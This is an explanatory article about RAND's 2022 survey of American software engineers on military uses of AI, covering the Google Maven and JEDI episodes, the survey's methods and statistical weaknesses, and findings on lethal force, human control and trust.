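# James Ryseff's RAND survey of software engineers on military AI

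## Why did the Pentagon ask software engineers about military AI?

RAND's *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence* is a 2022 report on how American software engineers view military uses of artificial intelligence (AI). The US Defense Department (DoD, or the Pentagon) paid the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research institute, for the work. The researchers surveyed 1,178 engineers, drawn from large software companies, defense contractors and computer science graduates, and asked them which military uses of AI they would accept and whom they trusted. The "civil-military divide" in the title is a gap in values, trust or experience between the armed forces and civilians, in this case software engineers.

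James Ryseff, a technical analyst at RAND, led the study. According to the biography in his *How to (Actually) Recruit Talent for the AI Challenge* (2020), he had worked for 13 years as a software engineer at Microsoft, SAP, Google and other companies. He holds a bachelor's degree in computer science and a master's in security studies. He set out to survey staff at companies that included two of his former employers, Google and Microsoft.

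### Project Maven and JEDI

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to bring AI into military targeting and intelligence work, and Google joined as a contractor. SiliconANGLE's *Thousands of Google employees don’t want to help Pentagon wage war* (2018) describes Google's role as searching thousands of hours of drone footage from Iraq and Syria and flagging images for a human to review. Katrina Manson, a reporter who has written a history of the project, said in an interview for Hendrix's *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that Google was to supply algorithms that find and classify objects in drone video. It was also to supply a map display that would place those objects by their coordinates, which Manson called "a kind of Google Earth for war". The early algorithms examined each frame of the video separately, so in a first trial in Somalia the markings on the screen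 flickered as the software found an object in one frame and lost it in the next. The analysts there soon stopped using it.

The Maven contract was worth about $9 million, a small sum for Google. The columnist David Ignatius, in *Pentagon seeks to gain trust of computer engineers*, wrote that senior executives wanted more national security business but kept quiet about Maven inside the company, and that employees felt misled when they learned of it. Google's part in the project became public in March 2018. By April 4 more than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018). The count later passed 4,000. The letter said that Google "should not be in the business of war" and asked Pichai to cancel Maven and to adopt and enforce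 a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. It also argued that the work would damage Google's brand and make it harder to hire, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*.

A Google spokesperson defended the software in a statement reprinted by Fortune (2018), saying that it flagged images for people to look at and was "for non-offensive uses only". That may have fairly described Google's own task, but the wider project went further, according to Manson's reporting. She told Hendrix that the Maven team was also translating captured documents and trying, even at the beginning, to put AI on board drones and perhaps missiles. She thought the campaigners' worries were well founded.

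Several employees resigned, and the protest led Google not to renew the contract. The Pentagon had badly wanted Google as a supplier, but it continued the project with Palantir, a data analysis company, which developed the map display into what is now the Maven Smart System. Every US combatant command was using that system by April 2026, according to Manson.

In June 2018 Google published AI principles in which it pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. (It dropped the pledge in February 2025, as Nolan reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026).) In October 2018 the Pentagon was seeking a company to run the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, or JEDI, a cloud computing system for its data, under a contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. On October 8, days before the deadline,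 Google announced that it would not bid, citing its AI principles.

It is hard to say how much employees influenced this second withdrawal. In *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*, Fox Business quoted a spokesperson who said that Google could not be sure JEDI would fit its AI principles and that parts of the work fell outside the government certifications it then held. Google and other bidders had also wanted the Pentagon to divide the contract among several companies, as Detrick noted in *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract* (2018). Google still wanted government work, and that same week one of its executives, Aileen Black, said it was "heavily pursuing" government contracts open to more than one cloud provider (Edwards, 2018).

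### What the sponsors wanted to know

Pentagon officials were worried about where AI talent now worked, not about the loss of a $9 million contract in itself. In a companion report to the survey, *Comparing the Organizational Cultures of the Department of Defense and Silicon Valley*, Voss and Ryseff (2022) explain that the department no longer drives research spending on advanced technologies. Large software companies employ most of the AI specialists, provide most of the capital, and earn most of their revenue outside the department. Google could therefore turn down the department, which a traditional defense contractor can't easily do because the department is its main customer. According to Ignatius, Pichai was moved above all by the opposition of some of the top engineers on whom the company's future depended.

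A US agency must get approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget before surveying the public. The U.S. Department of Defense's application for this study, *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies*, is the plainest statement of why the Pentagon wanted it. Officials wrote that Google's engineers had "forced" the company to abandon Maven and withdraw from JEDI. That is about right for Maven, but for JEDI it leaves out the certifications and the dispute over terms. Officials saw two refusals in one year, with the same people behind both. They warned that the divide between engineers and the military might limit the department's access to the best people and technology if nobody understood and addressed it.

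They were just as blunt that most commentary on the rift drew on the commentators' own preconceptions or on "anecdotes about the opinions of individual engineers". Nobody could tell whether it reflected the views of engineers at these companies or in the industry at large. The complaint was fair, because the four thousand signatures showed only that a large group at Google objected strongly enough to sign a letter their employer would read. They didn't show what everyone else at Google, or anyone at Microsoft or Amazon, thought.

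Two Pentagon offices funded the research. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) was then a new office for bringing AI into the armed forces, and the Office of Net Assessment studies long-term military competition. The application listed a cost of $650,000 over 18 months for design, fieldwork and analysis. Ryseff had already worked on a large RAND team that reviewed the Pentagon's AI efforts in *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2020). Nextgov reported the public notice of the survey in January 2020 in *What Do You Think About Artificial Intelligence*. The Pentagon invited comments for 60 days and received none.

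The sponsors mainly wanted to learn how engineers at the leading software companies judge the ethics of using AI for national security. The officials described these engineers as people with little or no contact with the military, some of whom had strong ethical objections to building the software it needed. They also wanted to know where such objections came from. Engineers who understand AI well might see dangers in it that others miss, or software engineers everywhere might share the same doubts, including those who chose to work for defense contractors. To separate these possibilities, the researchers needed comparison groups, so Ryseff's recruitment plan for *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence* reached well beyond Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The application also provided for focus groups, since a questionnaire can record that someone distrusts an institution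 but is poorly suited to finding out why.

The Pentagon had its own interest in the survey. It was a customer trying to find out why some of its suppliers' staff disliked it. The application treats their objections mainly as a risk to defense purchasing and does not suggest that the engineers might be right. Still, the officials committed RAND to publishing the results whatever they were, and nobody had a good answer to the question they asked.

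### Rival accounts of the rift

Commentators disagreed about whether the trouble lay in engineers' values. Ignatius, writing in early 2019, attributed it to values and trust. Many of the engineers had grown up amid Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance, and many weren't American. He describes a Pentagon official who assured a leading AI engineer that the Constitution and the Bill of Rights would prevent abuses. The engineer replied that these protections meant little to him because he was not a US citizen. Brian Schimpf of Anduril, a military technology company, described the same resistance less sympathetically. "The belief [in Silicon Valley] is somehow that the military shouldn’t have these technologies," he said in Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense* (2020).

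The Pentagon had already acted on this diagnosis. In October 2018 its Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, began drafting ethical principles for military AI, and deliberately invited critics of the department and engineers who had never worked with it. That approach makes sense only if the objections were about conduct and better rules could answer them. But the evidence that the objections were widespread was a petition at one company and stories like the one about the Bill of Rights. The survey was meant to provide better evidence.

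A related explanation is more about culture than ethics. Voss and Ryseff measured the cultural gap by comparing the language of official documents from the Pentagon and Silicon Valley companies. The two differed most on a sense of duty, and also differed widely on hierarchy. They were closer on other dimensions, including "adhocracy", management researchers' term for a taste for innovation and flexible organisation. But official documents reflect how an institution wants to be seen, and a company's engineers may believe very little of what is in them.

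Rachel Olney (2019), in *The Rift Between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon Is Economic, Not Moral*, rejected all of this. Olney was a doctoral student at Stanford and the founder of Geosite, a startup that sells tools for geographic data. She thought that talk of millennial consciences distracted from the simpler problem that the Pentagon is a bad customer. Investors give a startup at most 18 months to begin earning revenue, so if the department takes two years to sign a contract, the company may fail before the money arrives. The Pentagon also offered perhaps a couple of opportunities a year, whereas Olney counted 20,000 businesses in the first market for her own product, where losing any one sale hardly mattered. She cited unfinished research by a Stanford colleague, Jason Rathje, which found that companies with Defense Department grants grew much more slowly than comparable companies without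 them. She guessed that military work pulls a young company away from its product plan, though it is also possible that slow-growing companies are more likely to seek grants.

She is persuasive about startups and was writing from experience. She had founded Geosite to help special forces but was spending most of her time selling to the energy industry. Her evidence that engineers have no moral objection is much weaker. She cited the Stanford course on technology and national security that she helped to teach, which fills up with 200 students every year, and a Reagan Institute survey that found millennials about as confident in the military as their elders. But students who sign up for a course on national security are likely to care about it already, and a survey of millennials in general doesn't show what AI engineers at Google think.

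Google is also the hard case for Olney's theory, because it was in no danger of running out of money. She argued that Maven was too small to justify the bad publicity, and that Google would never have dropped out of the bidding for the $10 billion JEDI contract if it had thought it could beat Amazon, which had built the CIA's cloud. Her point about JEDI is plausible but unproven. Her point about Maven is weaker, because she accepts that an employee petition drove the decision, and the bad publicity existed only because thousands of employees objected on moral grounds.

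In an early article, published in 2020, Ryseff also gave practical reasons why the Pentagon too often loses recruits to technology companies: jobs in the wrong cities, managers who want recruits to stay for a whole career, and a wait of half a year or more for a security clearance. The article hardly mentions ethics, so he presumably did not take the answer for granted when he later designed a survey about moral objections.

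The anthropologist Roberto González went further than either of them, arguing in 2024 that the divide is largely a myth because the big technology companies hold such large military contracts. The events of 2018 and 2019 give his argument considerable support, since the industry was pursuing more Pentagon work in those years. Amazon and Microsoft already dominated the national security business that Google's executives wanted to enter. Both companies faced protests from their own staff, but their leaders said publicly that they would continue doing classified work. Both also stayed in the competition for JEDI, a contract more than a thousand times the size of the one that Google gave up over Maven.

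However, executives sign the contracts, and the Pentagon was asking about engineers. A company can sell to the military while much of its staff wishes it wouldn't, so González could be right about the companies and Ignatius about their employees. A survey of attitudes can show whether the employees who signed petitions spoke for most of their colleagues or for a committed few. To find out how much business the companies do with the armed forces, the place to look is procurement records.

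The survey also can't test most of what Olney claimed, because engineers' opinions don't show how long the Pentagon takes to award a contract or how that delay affects a startup. It could support her explanation only indirectly. If engineers turned out to be comfortable with military work, the moral explanation would be much less convincing, which would make hers more plausible. A survey can test the moral explanation directly. If it is correct, engineers at Google, Microsoft and Amazon should reject many military uses of AI, and should reject them more often than engineers at defense contractors do. They should also trust the Pentagon less.

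## How was the survey done, and how far can its figures be trusted?

RAND ran the survey online between December 2020 and April 2021, according to Edwards's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley Over Military Use* (2022). The respondents were employees of three large software companies (the "Silicon Valley" group), employees of defense contractors, and alumni of universities with top-ranked computer science departments. RAND's summary, which UNDEF's *La inteligencia artificial (IA) es clave para el ejército de EEUU* reproduces on the website of Argentina's defense university, doesn't name the three companies. They were probably Google, Microsoft and Amazon, because Ryseff planned to recruit up to 500 employees from each. "Silicon Valley" is a loose label, since Microsoft and Amazon both have their headquarters in the Seattle area.

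### Plan and outcome

The Pentagon had planned a much bigger survey. The Department of Defense's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* (July 2020) listed 5,210 participants, including members of the general public. The department's application lists 4,210 and leaves the public out, so officials had presumably dropped a public sample of 1,000. That was a loss, because nobody can compare the engineers' answers with the general public's answers to the same questions. The application still provided for 3,000 software engineers and 1,000 employees of defense and aerospace companies, with the remaining 210 places going to focus groups.

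RAND received 1,178 replies. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, in which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compares RAND's survey with its own, puts the response rate at 1.1%. That implies about 107,000 invitations. The *Supporting Statement*, the statistical plan that accompanied the application, assumed a rate of 10% and suggested that even this might be too pessimistic, since the subject might entice engineers to take part. At 10%, the same number of invitations would have brought in more than 10,000 replies. (CSET's own survey did about as badly, at 1.4%.)

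The planners intended to find engineers through advertisements on sites such as LinkedIn and Facebook, and through emails to people on commercial contact lists. Each person on the lists could receive an invitation and up to three reminders. The questionnaire took about 15 minutes, and RAND offered no payment because it could not afford enough to motivate such highly paid people.

This method produces a non-probability sample, in which nobody knows how likely any given engineer was to be included. An engineer with an up-to-date LinkedIn profile is easier to find than one without, and the commercial lists are incomplete. The third group was also narrower than planned. The *Supporting Statement* defined it as anyone with a suitable job title or a computer science degree, and put the number of software engineers at about 1.4 million. Alumni of the best departments are a small and unusual part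 of that population. The Pentagon may learn a good deal from their answers about the views of people Google might hire, but little about those of programmers at a regional bank.

### Scenarios, comfort and willingness

The questionnaire mainly asked respondents how comfortable they were with short scenarios in which the US military uses AI. According to the summary that UNDEF reproduces, the scenarios differed in how close the AI was to the fighting, how much destruction the action caused and how much people supervised the algorithm. In the mildest scenarios, CSET lists AI that audits financial transactions or helps in natural disasters. In others, AI organised battlefield supplies or used force to intercept unmanned weapons. In the most extreme, AI used lethal force without supervision.

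This is better than asking engineers whether they support "military AI", which covers both payroll software and autonomous weapons. It also helps to show what they object to. In one scenario AI recommends lethal force and a human decides, while in another AI uses lethal force unsupervised. Both involve killing, so a difference between the answers probably reflects the loss of human control. Other comparisons are harder to interpret. Auditing accounts and unsupervised killing differ in all three respects, so it's unclear which one explains a gap in the answers. CSET notes that its own survey included an experiment, but says only that RAND's researchers asked about a range of applications.

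The scenario results are best read as measures of how comfortable engineers were with military uses of AI, not of whether they would personally work on them. According to RAND's catalogue entry for Ryseff's report, the survey covered engineers' "willingness to contribute" to Pentagon AI projects. But CSET says the main difference between RAND's survey and its own is that RAND asked about comfort with military uses, while CSET asked whether people would work on such projects. CSET's account is more specific and fits RAND's own summary.

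Someone may approve of the Army using AI to manage its supplies but refuse to work on the software because of the pay, the location or the wait for a security clearance. People may also object to a project without leaving their jobs. More than 4,000 Google employees signed the letter against Maven, but only a few resigned over it. CSET calls its willingness question an assessment of behaviour, but this overstates what it measures, because respondents were answering about a hypothetical project rather than deciding whether to take a real job.

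Later researchers have asked about willingness more precisely. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of computer science students' job searches in Canada and the United States, offers students four statements about military work: they have no concern, they avoid only teams that directly supply the military, they avoid teams that may do so indirectly, or they refuse to apply to any company with military contracts. The Pentagon could learn from RAND's scenarios that an engineer disliked autonomous weapons, but not whether the engineer would leave a company that built them or ask for a different team.

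### The focus groups

The U.S. Department of Defense planned to recruit 30 software engineers and 40 students from leading computer science departments for focus groups, using industry conferences, university mailing lists and commercial agencies. RAND would summarise the discussions in prose and use them to explain ambiguous or unexpected survey results.

RAND's question guide begins with which news sources participants trust. The moderator then asks them to name military uses of AI and say which ones worry or excite them. Next come questions about what would affect whether an engineer wanted to work on such software, and what has shaped participants' beliefs about how the Pentagon will behave. In a long section on trust, the moderator asks whether the government, the Pentagon and the heads of technology companies are truthful, and whether any US government, current or future, can be trusted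 to use technology ethically. The remaining questions cover threats to the United States, justifiable reasons for war and, if time allows, participants' own military connections.

These are good questions for the purpose, and some address willingness directly. The follow-up questions on trust are more doubtful. After asking whether the Pentagon is truthful, the moderator asks for the most common reasons it may "conceal information or mislead the American public", which assumes it sometimes does. The schedule was also crowded. The guide told participants to expect about 60 minutes, although the application allowed 90.

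It is unclear whether any of these discussions took place. The fieldwork took place in the middle of the COVID-19 pandemic, when most conferences had moved online. RAND's summary describes only a survey, and CSET's comparison uses only survey answers. The companion report by Voss and Ryseff relied on official documents. If the groups did meet, the published findings show no sign of it, and explanations of why engineers answered as they did are still largely inferred.

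### Margins of error

The *Supporting Statement* contains a statistical mistake that makes small samples look twice as precise as they are. It says that 100 replies, with half the respondents choosing an answer, give a margin of error of 5 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from 45% to 55%. But 5 points is the standard error, the typical distance between a random sample's result and the true figure. To get a 95% margin, a statistician multiplies the standard error by about 1.96:

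margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

*p* is the share of respondents giving the answer and *n* is the number of replies. With *p* at 0.5 and *n* at 100, the margin of error is 9.8 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 40% to 60%. The same mistake affects the other sample sizes in the plan.

| Replies | Margin in the plan | Correct 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | 9.8 points |
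| 250 | 3.2 points | 6.2 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 4.4 points |

The planners concluded that 100 replies from each group would be enough for a 5-point margin of error, but they needed about 385 from each. Their next calculation is sound. If 50% of one group of 100 give an answer, 69% of another group of 100 must give it before the survey can reliably detect a difference. That 19-point gap is right if "reliably" means four times out of five, and the planners should have seen from it that the 5-point margin was wrong.

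The mistake is in the plan and may not have carried over into the published results. The correct margin of error for all 1,178 respondents is about 2.9 percentage points. Edwards and CSET both give the total number of respondents but not the number in each of the three groups. If the groups were equal in size, each would have had about 393 members and a margin of roughly 5 points.

All these margins measure the chance variation expected in a random sample, where every engineer has a known probability of selection. RAND's sample did not meet that condition, so even the corrected margins understate the uncertainty, perhaps by a lot.

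### The engineers who did not reply

Nearly 99% of the people invited did not take part. Many may never have seen the email, which could have gone to an old address or a spam folder, so their opinions would not explain why they didn't respond. But if people's views on military AI affected whether they answered, the survey's figures could misrepresent the opinions of the whole group invited.

The survey's figures could be far off if people who object to some use of AI were more or less likely to reply than everyone else. Suppose 33 of every 100 respondents object, roughly the share of the Silicon Valley group that RAND found uncomfortable with lethal uses. If objectors replied at a rate of 0.5% and everyone else at 1%, the 33 objectors would represent 6,600 people invited and the other 67 respondents would represent 6,700, so the true share of objectors would be about 50%. If objectors instead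 replied at 2% and everyone else still at 1%, the 33 would represent only 1,650 people, and the true share would be about 20%.

The same survey result could arise if half of the engineers object and one objector in 200 answers an email, or if a fifth object and one in 50 answers. A larger sample recruited in the same way would not help, because it would reduce random error but not the bias from unequal response rates.

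The invitation gives reasons to expect bias in both directions. In it, RAND announced a survey about "ethical issues" in the Pentagon's use of AI and named the JAIC as the funder. RAND promised confidentiality and said it would report only summary results, but added that the Defense Department would "have access to the survey responses". Engineers who distrusted the Pentagon had an obvious reason not to respond. However, the invitation also offered a chance to influence government policy, which might have appealed most to people who wanted that policy to change.

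The engineers' worry about privacy was reasonable. In the data safeguarding plan for RAND's *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide*, the researchers promised to remove names before giving the Pentagon a copy of the data. They also acknowledged that someone might infer a respondent's identity from a job title and employment history, and that disclosing attitudes toward the US government could carry some risk. Worry about privacy could have affected the answers as well as the response rate, especially among engineers at defense contractors, whose employers depend on the Pentagon. The survey seems more likely to understate objections than to exaggerate them, but that is a guess about people who didn't share their views.

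The planners knew about the problem and proposed to compare respondents with the wider population and adjust for differences. If young engineers were underrepresented, for example, each young respondent would count for more. Such weighting works only for characteristics that researchers can measure in both the sample and the population. If engineers who distrust the Pentagon are less likely to reply than others of the same age and job, weighting by age and job can't correct for that. Weighting also reduces precision, because a few heavily weighted respondents can change the result. RAND does not say in its summary whether it weighted the final figures.

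Outside researchers would need the individual answers to test the survey's figures. Mehrotra (2023), in *DOD OMB Control No*, used the Freedom of Information Act to ask the Pentagon for every response. The correspondence he published contains only interim replies.

### What comparisons can still show

Before the survey began, RAND's researchers tested the questions on nine people and then revised the wording. They used cognitive interviews, in which participants typically explain how they understand each question. Nine is a reasonable number for catching confusing phrases. The interviews make it more likely that respondents understood the scenarios as RAND intended, but they don't correct for any bias in who chose to respond.

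Comparing the groups is a more important safeguard, because a bias that is equally strong in both cannot reverse their order. Suppose, again for illustration, that 33% of respondents at software companies object to a use, against 20% at defense contractors. If objectors in both groups were half as likely to reply as their colleagues, the true figures would be about 50% and 33%. If they were twice as likely, the figures would be about 20% and 11%. In both cases, the software companies have a larger share of objectors.

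However, non-response bias may not have been equally strong in both groups. Engineers at Google probably react differently to an email that mentions Pentagon funding than engineers at a company whose main customer is the Pentagon. In this example, the whole 13-point gap could be an artefact if non-response halved the ratio of objectors to others among the contractors' replies and didn't affect the software companies' replies. Small differences between the groups are therefore weak evidence, though it would be hard to attribute a very large one to non-response alone.

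Differences between scenarios are more reliable still, since they don't depend on two groups reacting to the invitation in the same way. If respondents readily accept AI for disaster relief and reject it for unsupervised killing, a low response rate is unlikely to have created the whole contrast. It could have enlarged it, though, because engineers who oppose all military work would reject both uses, and they had the least reason to answer an email about a Pentagon-funded study.

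## Which military uses did engineers accept, and whom did they trust?

The engineers accepted most of the uses RAND described, but many objected to AI that helps kill people. According to CSET, respondents were "overwhelmingly comfortable" with using AI for auditing, disaster relief, battlefield supply chains and intercepting unmanned weapons, which RAND classed as protective and non-battlefield uses. However, 71% were uncomfortable with AI that uses lethal force without supervision.

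Some of the uses labeled "non-battlefield" are closely tied to combat. A battlefield supply chain carries ammunition as well as food, and a system that shoots down drones is a weapon. Engineers who wanted no part in war would presumably have objected to both, but few did. CSET found that only a few respondents were extremely concerned about every use.

### Lethal force and human control

Human oversight seems to have mattered a great deal to the engineers. CSET reports significant concern about lethal force even when AI only recommends it and a person decides, but gives a figure (71%) only for unsupervised force. According to RAND's summary, which UNDEF reproduces, about a third of the Silicon Valley group were uncomfortable with "lethal use cases", but the summary doesn't specify which ones.

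The 71% and one-third figures probably describe different scenarios. If the survey's three groups were equal in size and only 33% of the Silicon Valley group objected to unsupervised killing, the other two groups would have had to average 90% for the total to reach 71%. Engineers at defense contractors are unlikely to have been that much more worried than engineers at Google. The one-third figure probably refers to the scenario in which a person decides, or to an average across several lethal scenarios.

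If the figure refers to the scenario in which a person decides, removing that person roughly doubled the share of engineers who were uncomfortable. If it is an average that includes unsupervised force, discomfort with the human-controlled version was below that average, and oversight had a larger effect. The comparison is rough because one figure covers the Silicon Valley group and the other covers everyone, but the difference is wide enough that the low response rate probably doesn't explain all of it.

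Many of these engineers would apparently let software pick out a target as long as a person decided whether to attack it. Google's spokesperson had defended Maven in similar terms. Perhaps two-thirds of the Silicon Valley group could have tolerated a project like Maven. The remaining third is still a large share, and Google gave up the Maven contract after a much smaller share of its staff signed a protest letter.

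Twenty-nine percent of respondents did not report discomfort with unsupervised killing, though some of them may have been neutral or undecided. CSET calls respondents "uniformly uncomfortable" with this use, which presumably means that most people in each group were uncomfortable.

The evidence on destructiveness is less clear. Respondents readily accepted AI that uses force against unmanned weapons, but were much more worried when the target was a person. This is consistent with the engineers caring about what the force destroys. However, shooting down an incoming drone is also clearly defensive, while a lethal strike may not be, so the purpose of the force could explain part of the difference.

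CSET lists "reduction in physical proximity to the battlefield" among the things that changed people's comfort. Read literally, this means moving AI further from the fighting, but CSET does not explain whether that made people more or less comfortable. Being near the fighting did not by itself make a use unacceptable, since the engineers were happy for AI to organise supplies on a battlefield.

### Threats and justified wars

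Few of the respondents who objected to unsupervised lethal force were pacifists. Nearly 90% of all respondents thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies against foreign aggression. Even if the other 10% or so were all among the 71% who objected to unsupervised lethal force, at least 60% of respondents, or more than four in five objectors, must have supported a defensive war.

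These views are consistent. Philosophers and lawyers have long distinguished between when a country may go to war and how it may fight, and someone who wants NATO defended can still oppose poison gas. Engineers may also object because they have seen software fail in ways that nobody predicted. Many people outside engineering share the objection. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 79% of American adults want a human to make the final decision on any use of lethal force.

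The question about defending the country and its allies was an easy one, though, because repelling an invasion is about the least controversial reason for a war. Maven's drones were flying over Iraq, Syria and Somalia in campaigns against insurgents and terrorist groups, and an engineer could support defending Poland but object to those campaigns. The 90% figure shows that these engineers accepted the military's basic purpose, but not how many of them approved of what it was doing in 2018.

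The engineers also agreed with the Pentagon about who its adversaries were. More than 75% in each of the three groups regarded Russia and China as serious threats. More than 66% in each group called cyberattacks a critical threat (Edwards 2022). RAND concluded that technology workers worried most about cyberattacks. The 66% figure is lower, but the two percentages probably aren't directly comparable because "critical" is a stronger word than "serious".

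Cyberattacks were also in the news throughout the survey. In December 2020, the month it opened, investigators revealed that hackers had entered US government networks through software from the company SolarWinds, and the US government later blamed Russian intelligence. In March 2021 Microsoft announced that a group working from China had been breaking into its customers' email servers. Some respondents may have spent those months repairing the damage. Respondents' concern about cyberattacks was reasonable, but the survey might have found less of it in a year with fewer major attacks.

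The answers about Russia are more impressive because RAND collected them at least ten months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The report came out that spring, when such views were much less surprising.

### Trust in leaders

RAND found that software engineers distrusted people in charge generally. They trusted the chief executives of technology companies almost as little as they trusted elected officials or the heads of federal agencies. The Pentagon had been worried that engineers distrusted it.

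If the moral explanation of the rift were correct, the Silicon Valley group should have trusted the Pentagon less than the contractors' engineers did. RAND's summary reports low trust among technology workers as a whole and mentions no such gap. A modest gap could still exist, but the researchers would probably have highlighted a large one, since the study was about such differences. Edwards also wrote that the survey showed more similarities than differences in the three groups' attitudes.

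The low trust in chief executives matters because the Pentagon normally dealt with them. An executive who signs a contract may be unable to reassure the staff who have to carry it out. RAND's researchers had anticipated this problem in their question guide for the focus groups, *Exploring Views about the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, in which the moderator asks what chief executives might try to conceal from their employees about their dealings with governments. Google's executives had kept quiet about Maven inside the company, so some participants would have had an example to give.

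Low trust in government officials may have had more to do with national politics than with military AI. RAND was collecting answers when a crowd attacked the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, and when Joe Biden replaced Donald Trump two weeks later. People who answered in December were therefore judging different agency heads from those who answered in April.

An engineer may respect soldiers but distrust the leaders who give them orders. This distrust could explain some of the unease about lethal AI, because the people who build a weapon can't choose which government will use it in ten years.

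### Does contact build trust?

The groups differed most clearly in their experience of the military. Almost 20% of the engineers at defense contractors had served in the US armed forces, compared with less than 2% of the Silicon Valley group. An engineer at a contractor is likely to work with several veterans, while one at Google could easily go years without working closely with any.

RAND's researchers suggested that more contact might help to build trust, which is plausible, but the survey is weak evidence for it. The *Supporting Statement* describes a single round of data collection, so RAND could observe whether people with military connections were more trusting but not whether the connections were the cause. People who already trust the military are more likely to enlist, and veterans are more likely to take jobs at contractors, where their experience and security clearances are valuable.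 Family background could also produce both the trust and the contact, as it might for the daughter of an Air Force officer.

The planners intended to use regression where appropriate, which can compare people who are alike in age, education and other recorded characteristics. Regression can't adjust for how much someone trusted the military before meeting anyone in it, because a one-time survey doesn't record that.

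The Silicon Valley group also had too few veterans to estimate the effect of military service on Google's engineers. If the three groups were of equal size, it contained at most seven. The contractors' group would have had nearly 80, enough for a rough comparison, but all of them had chosen to work in the defense industry.

An experiment would better show how contact with the military affects engineers' trust. The Pentagon could invite engineers to spend a week with a military unit, choose among the volunteers by lottery, and survey all of them before and after. The results would apply only to people willing to go, but the lottery would make it unlikely that earlier opinions explained any difference between the two groups. Contact might also reduce trust. For example, a Google engineer who learned from a friendly officer that the Maven team wanted to put AI on board drones might have signed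 the letter sooner.

### Duty and hierarchy in official documents

A lack of contact would matter more if the two sides also had different ideas of how an organisation should work. Voss and Ryseff looked for such differences in official documents, comparing the two sides on five well-studied types of organisational culture. RAND published their study in June 2022.

| Culture type | What it emphasises | Gap between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley |
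|---|---|---|
| Sense of duty | Service and obligation | Widest |
| Hierarchy | Rank, rules and control | Wide, with the Pentagon much more hierarchical |
| Adhocracy | Innovation and flexibility | Notable convergence |
| Market | Competition and results | Relatively small, with Silicon Valley higher |
| Clan | Teamwork and loyalty | Smallest |

The small gap on clan culture is easy to believe, because military units and software companies both emphasize that they want their members to feel part of a close team.

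The convergence on adhocracy deserves more suspicion because, as Voss and Ryseff note, the Pentagon's leaders want its culture to become more innovative and agile. Such leaders will use the language of innovation in their documents whether or not anything has changed. Voss and Ryseff thought adhocracy may have influenced the Pentagon more than earlier research had recognised, but the documents are better evidence that its leaders admire it. Finding out whether the department has become more flexible would require looking at how long it takes to approve a project or hire a programmer.

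The gap on duty is probably real, but it is weaker evidence about engineers than it seems. A software company has little reason to write about duty to the nation in its official documents, but its employees may still feel that duty, and nearly 90% of the survey's respondents supported fighting to defend the country and its allies. The gap on hierarchy seems more likely to cause trouble, because an engineer who joins a military project has to work within the chain of command every day.

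Voss and Ryseff recommended that the Pentagon look for offices and officers who already value innovation and flexibility, and place like-minded people in units meant to be innovative. That could make the work more pleasant for willing engineers, but it would not help those who object to the software's purpose. Voss and Ryseff also wanted researchers to repeat the comparison over time to see whether Pentagon leaders were succeeding in changing the department's culture.

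### RAND's conclusion and proposals

RAND concluded that an "unbridgeable divide" between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon does not appear to exist. The survey supports this, as far as a survey with such a low response rate can. Engineers who share the Pentagon's view of its main adversaries, accept wars of defense and are comfortable with many military uses of AI have plenty to discuss with it. But a bridgeable divide can still be wide enough for the Pentagon to lose a supplier, and RAND reported a "meaningful difference" in comfort where lethal force was involved.

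The researchers presented their recommendations cautiously, mostly as ideas to explore or investigate, which was appropriate because they hadn't tested any of them. Before collecting any answers, they wrote in RAND's *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide Data Safeguarding Plan* that they hoped to "help bridge the gaps" between engineers and the national security community. Given that aim, it isn't surprising that they ended up recommending more conversation.

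The survey data best support cooperation against cyberattacks, which at least two-thirds of every group considered a critical threat. Such cooperation would also suit the companies, which have to defend their own networks anyway. But the National Security Agency, whose surveillance Snowden exposed, is part of the Defense Department, and engineers who would gladly help protect a hospital's computers may not want to help the agency with hacking.

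RAND also proposed more contact between engineers, military operators and the Pentagon's own technical experts, and specifically wanted to include "individual contributors", or employees who don't manage anyone. This fits the findings on trust, because engineers who don't much trust their chief executives are unlikely to be persuaded by meetings between those executives and generals. RAND also suggested helping the country's most experienced AI specialists learn how the Pentagon does its work and where their skills might be useful.

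The proposal to tell engineers more about how the military would use AI follows from the scenario results. Whether engineers accept a system depends heavily on who makes the final decision, and they can't tell that from a phrase such as "AI for drone video". RAND also suggested discussing the complex situations in which the military would use AI. Secrecy limits how much the Pentagon can disclose, and some engineers would like a project less once they understood it. But both they and the Pentagon would be better off if they learned what the project involved at the beginning rather than from a newspaper a year later.

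Finally, RAND suggested the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI as a basis for discussing what the technology should and should not be used for. The Pentagon adopted them in 2020, after "several high-profile Silicon Valley protests" (Page and Aiken, *What is the Future of the U.S. Department of Defense-Silicon Valley Relationship?*, 2021). The five principles are that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Staff must use appropriate judgment, remain responsible for the systems and try to minimise unintended bias. They must also understand how the systems work, test them for clearly defined uses and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways.

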